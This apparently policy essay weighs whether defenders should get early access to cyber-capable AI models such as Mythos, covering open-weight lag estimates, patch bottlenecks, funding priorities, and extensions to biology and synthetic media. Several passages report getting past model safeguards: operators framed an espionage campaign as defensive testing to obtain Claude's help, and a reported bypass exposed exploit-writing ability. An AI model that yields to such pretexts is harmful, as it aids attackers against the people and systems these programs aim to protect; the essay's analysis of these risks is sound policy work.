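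Claude Security gives customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. It searches their code and reports each flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, Anthropic considers direct, unrestricted access the riskiest arrangement and thinks the risk drops sharply when users receive only a patch or an alert. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way. But attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that customers own, but that condition is hard to enforce for open-source software, which anyone can copy.

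General release of a model depends on reliable safeguards. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable 5, which was already on general release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the department acted because there was a way around the safeguards, which exposed the ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. Fable 5 returned to international users on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

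Developers who release a model's weights permanently give up the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. But a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

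### The argument for a head start

Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy coined the term "differential access" in 2025. They argue that withholding a powerful model from everyone doesn't keep defenders safe, because attackers may steal it, build their own or wait for an equally capable open-weight model, and defenders will have had no chance to prepare. Releasing the model to everyone gives defenders no lead. They therefore recommend that developers give defenders access first, and limit access to fewer defenders when a model is more dangerous.

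Under one proposal, the owner of the most dangerous models might keep them and test defenders' systems on their behalf. For other models, priority would depend on how much other people rely on an organization and how well it can protect and use the model. A large developer of operating systems would rank high on both. Many people rely on a hospital, but it may have nobody who can run the model safely, so such organizations would get help mainly through their suppliers.

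The argument for giving defenders the strongest models first assumes that developers can tell defenders from attackers, that the head start lasts long enough for repairs to reach users, and that defenders use the time. All three have to hold, because even a long head start does little for a defender who can't fix anything.

### Telling defenders from attackers

A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of their intent. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, the operators got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing. Developers therefore need to check who users are and watch what they do.

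Vetting Apple or the Linux Foundation is easy, but vetting independent researchers is much harder because there may be tens of thousands of them. Excluding them would weaken defenses, since outside researchers found a large share of the additional flaws in Mosk's study. Monitoring how people use the models also conflicts with confidentiality. For example, a firm investigating a break-in at a hospital may have no right to let an AI developer store the hospital's records.

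Approved users also become targets, because anyone who steals their login can use the model too. Anthropic required new Glasswing partners to meet its security standards before getting access. This protects the model but disqualifies some organizations that need help.

Even developers can lose control of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and object to reports that the models had "gone rogue". The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes how three of Anthropic's models reached real organizations during misconfigured tests. Checking outside users would not have prevented either developer's failure.

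Developers can therefore identify a few hundred large defenders fairly reliably, but they can't identify everyone who does useful security work. They can offer products that return only findings to more people with less risk, as long as they check whose code is being searched.

### How long the head start lasts

How long the head start lasts depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, based partly on GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual lag at about eight months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* covers China's capabilities more broadly and reports that most assessments expect China to match the new models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

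If AISI's range applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early August and early November. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had measured.

A test in July showed that much of the lead remained. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its US counterpart, examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

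The agencies also had models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, while the best US models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the simulation had no defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

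These results probably overstate the practical lead over attackers. The agencies switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary users have to deal with those safeguards. Moonshot published K3's weights under a custom license, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, and an attacker could then use the model freely.

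Even a seven-month head start is too short for the hospital with the old scanner. Suppose that Mythos Preview found the flaw in the photograph library on its first day and the maintainer fixed it in two weeks. The scanner's manufacturer would still need eleven months to deliver the update. Depending on the length of the head start, attackers with a comparable model would have about four and a half to seven and a half months to search for the flaw before the scanner was protected. The web shops, which update overnight, would be protected months before attackers had such a model.

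### Removing hacking skill from an open-weight model

Moonshot tried to make its next model less useful to attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, about 30 weeks after Glasswing began.

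Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions, on a test of finding and exploiting flaws. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent and the filtered one 81.0, so filtering doubled the shortfall from a perfect score. The filtered model was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored only 33 percent according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The precautions removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over Kimi K3.

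One reason may be that Moonshot began with a model that already had these skills. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model uses the same base as K3, and most of the changes were made in later training. Removing data at that stage doesn't erase what the base model had already learned. The scores also don't show how much of the lost skill someone with the weights could restore through further training.

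Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That policy rules out a model better than every closed one but allows one that catches up with them, so it does little to preserve defenders' head start. Moonshot used its own test, so the 81 percent can't be compared with Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Still, the rise from 33 to 81 percent between one release and the next suggests that much of the lead measured in July had gone by late October.

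Filtering also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The test combined finding flaws with exploiting them, so it can't show which skill suffered more. The best filter would mostly remove the ability to write exploits, and developers could show whether theirs does by publishing separate scores for the two skills.

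### Whether defenders use the time

There is good evidence that searching for flaws early can keep attackers from using them. During safety tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI found a vulnerability in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI reports that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Several teams had apparently been relying on the flaw that Mozilla patched.

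In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. This overlap makes a head start more valuable, since defenders are more likely to find the flaws that attackers would have found. But duplicate reports also take up time that maintainers need for repairs.

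Other organizations face the same shortage of labor. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine to roughly 70 messages a month. He also quotes Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, who says that banks with access to frontier models have found flaws "they are not equipped to fix".

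Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China's zero-Covid policy kept the virus out for about two years, but many elderly people were still unvaccinated when it ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon think defenders could waste their head start in the same way. They want governments to decide whom to help first, turn models into tools that a hospital or water company can use, and send engineers to install them.

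Mosk's study and Mozilla's record with Firefox suggest that large companies have made the best use of early access so far. Glasswing's low patch rate for open-source projects shows that finding flaws early doesn't help much when nobody has time to fix them. A head start of months is most useful to organizations that can already repair software within weeks.

### Who is left out, and who decides

About 200 organizations joined Glasswing. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing directly reached at most one in a thousand of them. Many more benefit indirectly, because a fix in an Apple or Microsoft product protects everyone who installs it. This leaves out people who run unusual or homegrown software, as many of Murphy and Stone's late adopters do.

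The think tank R Street argues in *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* that rationing the leading tools is not the best strategy, because the basic task is still to find flaws and patch them. This is a fair criticism of a policy that only restricts access. But defenders find and patch flaws more effectively with a head start, so restricting access is compatible with R Street's approach.

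Other countries have a stronger complaint. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven* cites Rest of World reporting that most governments and central banks had no early access to Mythos Preview. In June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before supplying Mythos or Fable to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

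Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that another government can revoke it within days. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and even its European allies spent heavily on their own system. Few countries can afford to train frontier models, so they recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running open-weight models domestically and continuing to invest in basic security. Open-weight models are an uncertain fallback too, because in October China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities.

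Who chooses the recipients also matters. Anthropic's June expansion favored organizations where an attack could affect large numbers of people, usually more than 100 million. That criterion is sensible, but a private company set it, and that company has a commercial interest in which organizations depend on its products. Giving access to only some security firms can also distort competition between them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the Anthropic and OpenAI programs important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead its own program.

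A government can weigh public interests that a company may ignore, but it can also cut off allies without publishing its criteria, as it did in the June order. The dispute over cryptographic findings shows that an intelligence agency also has a conflict of interest. Whoever chooses the recipients should publish the criteria and let rejected organizations appeal.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that warnings about dangerous models serve as marketing. AI developers need enormous investment, and a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, the month after it launched Glasswing. The timing fits their suspicion but can't show why Anthropic restricted the model.

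A developer's warning about its model can be correct even if it also attracts investors. AISI independently confirmed that Mythos Preview's abilities were a large advance, and anyone can examine the published patches. But Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted access makes developers' claims harder to verify. Independent testers should therefore be among the first to get a restricted model, even though they don't repair anything.

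### What to fund first

Money for defense is limited too, and four simple rules could guide how to spend it.

One option is to defend the most depended-on software first, since one repair in a widely used library protects everyone who installs the new version. But popular projects may already have had plenty of attention. Anthropic's batch of reports to curl, for example, contained few vulnerabilities and no serious ones. A less famous library might yield more serious flaws for the same money. The choice should also depend on what attackers exploit. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, such as firewalls.

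The systems slowest to patch stay exposed longest after a flaw becomes public. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 systems use a library, and 9,000 of them install any fix within a month while 1,000 take eleven months. Producing the fix one month sooner prevents 10,000 system-months of exposure, one for each system. Cutting the slow group's delay from eleven months to one prevents the same amount, 1,000 × 10. The better investment then depends on what each improvement costs and how much harm a break-in would do. Hospitals and water plants deserve more weight than web shops because a break-in there would do more harm.

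Money for fixing software flaws helps most when it goes to the slowest step in the repair process. Suppose a project receives 20 correct reports of flaws a month and can fix five. After six months it has fixed 30 flaws and has 90 left. If a donor pays to double the number of reports, the project still fixes 30 and has 210 left. If the donor pays to double its capacity for repairs, it fixes 60. Once the project can write enough patches, the delay may move to releasing or installing them, so a fund has to keep measuring where the delay is.

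**Some designs remove whole classes of flaw**, so those flaws never need a report, a patch or an update. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. But old code written without that protection has to be rewritten, and in Anthropic and its partners' experience, maintainers have little spare time. Such designs also don't stop every kind of mistake. Java is memory-safe, yet DARPA's organizers still planted 23 flaws in Java programs.

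These rules work best together. A fund can choose which systems to help based on dependence and potential harm, then pay for the step that is the bottleneck in each. It should also reserve a fixed share for safer designs, because urgent reports will otherwise always take priority over the slow work that prevents future ones. Systems that are slow to patch need protection that works without a patch, such as stricter limits on network access.

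### One hospital and one library

Direct access to Mythos 5 would do little for the hospital with the old scanner, because the hospital doesn't have the scanner's source code and can't change the software without the manufacturer. The hospital also serves far fewer than 100 million people, so a fund that considered only how many people depend on an organization would pass it over.

The biggest bottleneck is the manufacturer's eleven months of safety testing. A fund could pay for a realistic simulation of the scanner and its network, where the manufacturer could test updates sooner and without risk to patients. ARPA-H's UPGRADE program is taking a similar approach, investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulations of entire hospitals. A successful tool could serve many hospitals, but each would still need staff who understand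 it well enough to supervise it.

Meanwhile, the hospital should list its devices, limit which computers can send files to the scanner and require two-factor authentication. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Basic measures therefore protect the hospital against many attacks that don't involve the scanner's flaw.

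The photograph library's volunteer maintainer can't read forty reports in a weekend, so more scanning would make matters worse. The best first purchase is a week of a security engineer's time to check the reports, write the missing patches with the maintainer and copy them into every supported release. Patch the Planet offers something close to this. The project could then apply for a grant to rewrite the part that reads incoming files in a memory-safe language. In such a language, the missing check would probably have caused a crash instead of letting the sender run commands.

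If the fund can afford to help only one, it should help the library before the hospital, because the scanner's manufacturer can't test anything until it has the library's fix. But helping only the library would leave the hospital exposed for most of another year.

### Who is paying for what

Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund fits several of these rules because it funds urgent patches as well as reusable tools and safer designs. It is starting with a small number of larger grants. However, the money comes as credits for using Claude, which The Next Web points out are no substitute for maintainers.

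Anthropic partly avoids that problem by directing the credits to organizations that help maintainers, since those organizations may already have staff. But $35 million in cash would help more where the main shortage is labor. If an engineer cost $5,000 a week (an invented figure), that sum would pay for 7,000 weeks of work, or about ten for each of the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic. The fund probably couldn't hire that many engineers at once, and credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, but a mix of cash and credits would still suit most small projects better than credits alone.

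Other commitments cover different parts of the work.

| Commitment | Size | What it provides | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits for using Claude | Organizations that help open-source maintainers |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 19 projects at launch | Engineers' time, subscriptions, tools and credits | Selected open-source projects |
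| ARPA-H's UPGRADE | More than $40 million | Tools for finding and patching flaws | Hospitals |
| Project Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat | $5 billion | Repairs to open-source packages at risk | Red Hat's business customers |
| The US government's Gold Eagle | Existing federal resources | A clearinghouse for receiving and patching flaws | Open-source software and critical infrastructure |

Lightwell is by far the largest, but its purpose is commercial. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that its mission is to serve enterprise customers whose open-source packages are at risk. Volunteers benefit if the fixes are contributed back to the public projects. Poireault counts at least five such industry projects and coalitions announced within about two months. Having several could spread the burden, or it could leave a maintainer dealing with five groups trying to help with the same flaw. A shared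 list of who is working on what would take very little to maintain and would prevent some of that duplication.

### Biology and media

Ee and Kraprayoon expect head starts for defenders to matter in biology and persuasion too, because new abilities in those fields could spread faster than institutions can adapt. The details differ enough that developers shouldn't copy the early-access programs used for software without adapting them.

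In biology, some defenders are easy to identify, since public health laboratories and DNA suppliers are established institutions. They also clearly need verified access, because safeguards led several frontier models to refuse some of Bhasin and colleagues' surveillance tasks. But they would need a much longer head start. The gap in DNA-order screening was published about two years after researchers first showed it to officials, and a software patch was enough to close much of it. A new vaccine also needs trials and factories. If open-weight models follow within months, most biological defenses have to be in place before a dangerous model exists.

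The funding rules carry over better. Screening software that many DNA suppliers share is like a widely used code library, because one improvement protects all of them. After a sewage alert, the main bottleneck may be a health department's capacity to confirm it. Cleaner indoor air is the nearest equivalent to a safer design, since it reduces the spread of many airborne germs without anyone having to identify them first.

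The difficulty with synthetic media is deciding who counts as a defender. A government office that applies as a fact-checker may want to suppress its critics, so developers should offer narrow tools instead of broad access. Before releasing a new video generator to the public, its makers could give sample videos to people who build detectors. Chandra and colleagues' results suggest this would help, because retraining greatly reduced how much performance their detectors lost on newer fakes.

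Even with more accurate detectors, newsrooms would still have to find out where a recording came from. That is usually the bottleneck, and it depends on people who can contact witnesses and compare footage. Signed records from cameras could remove some of this work, but they will take years to become common. For now, a small newsroom would probably gain more from another person who can trace recordings than from another detector.
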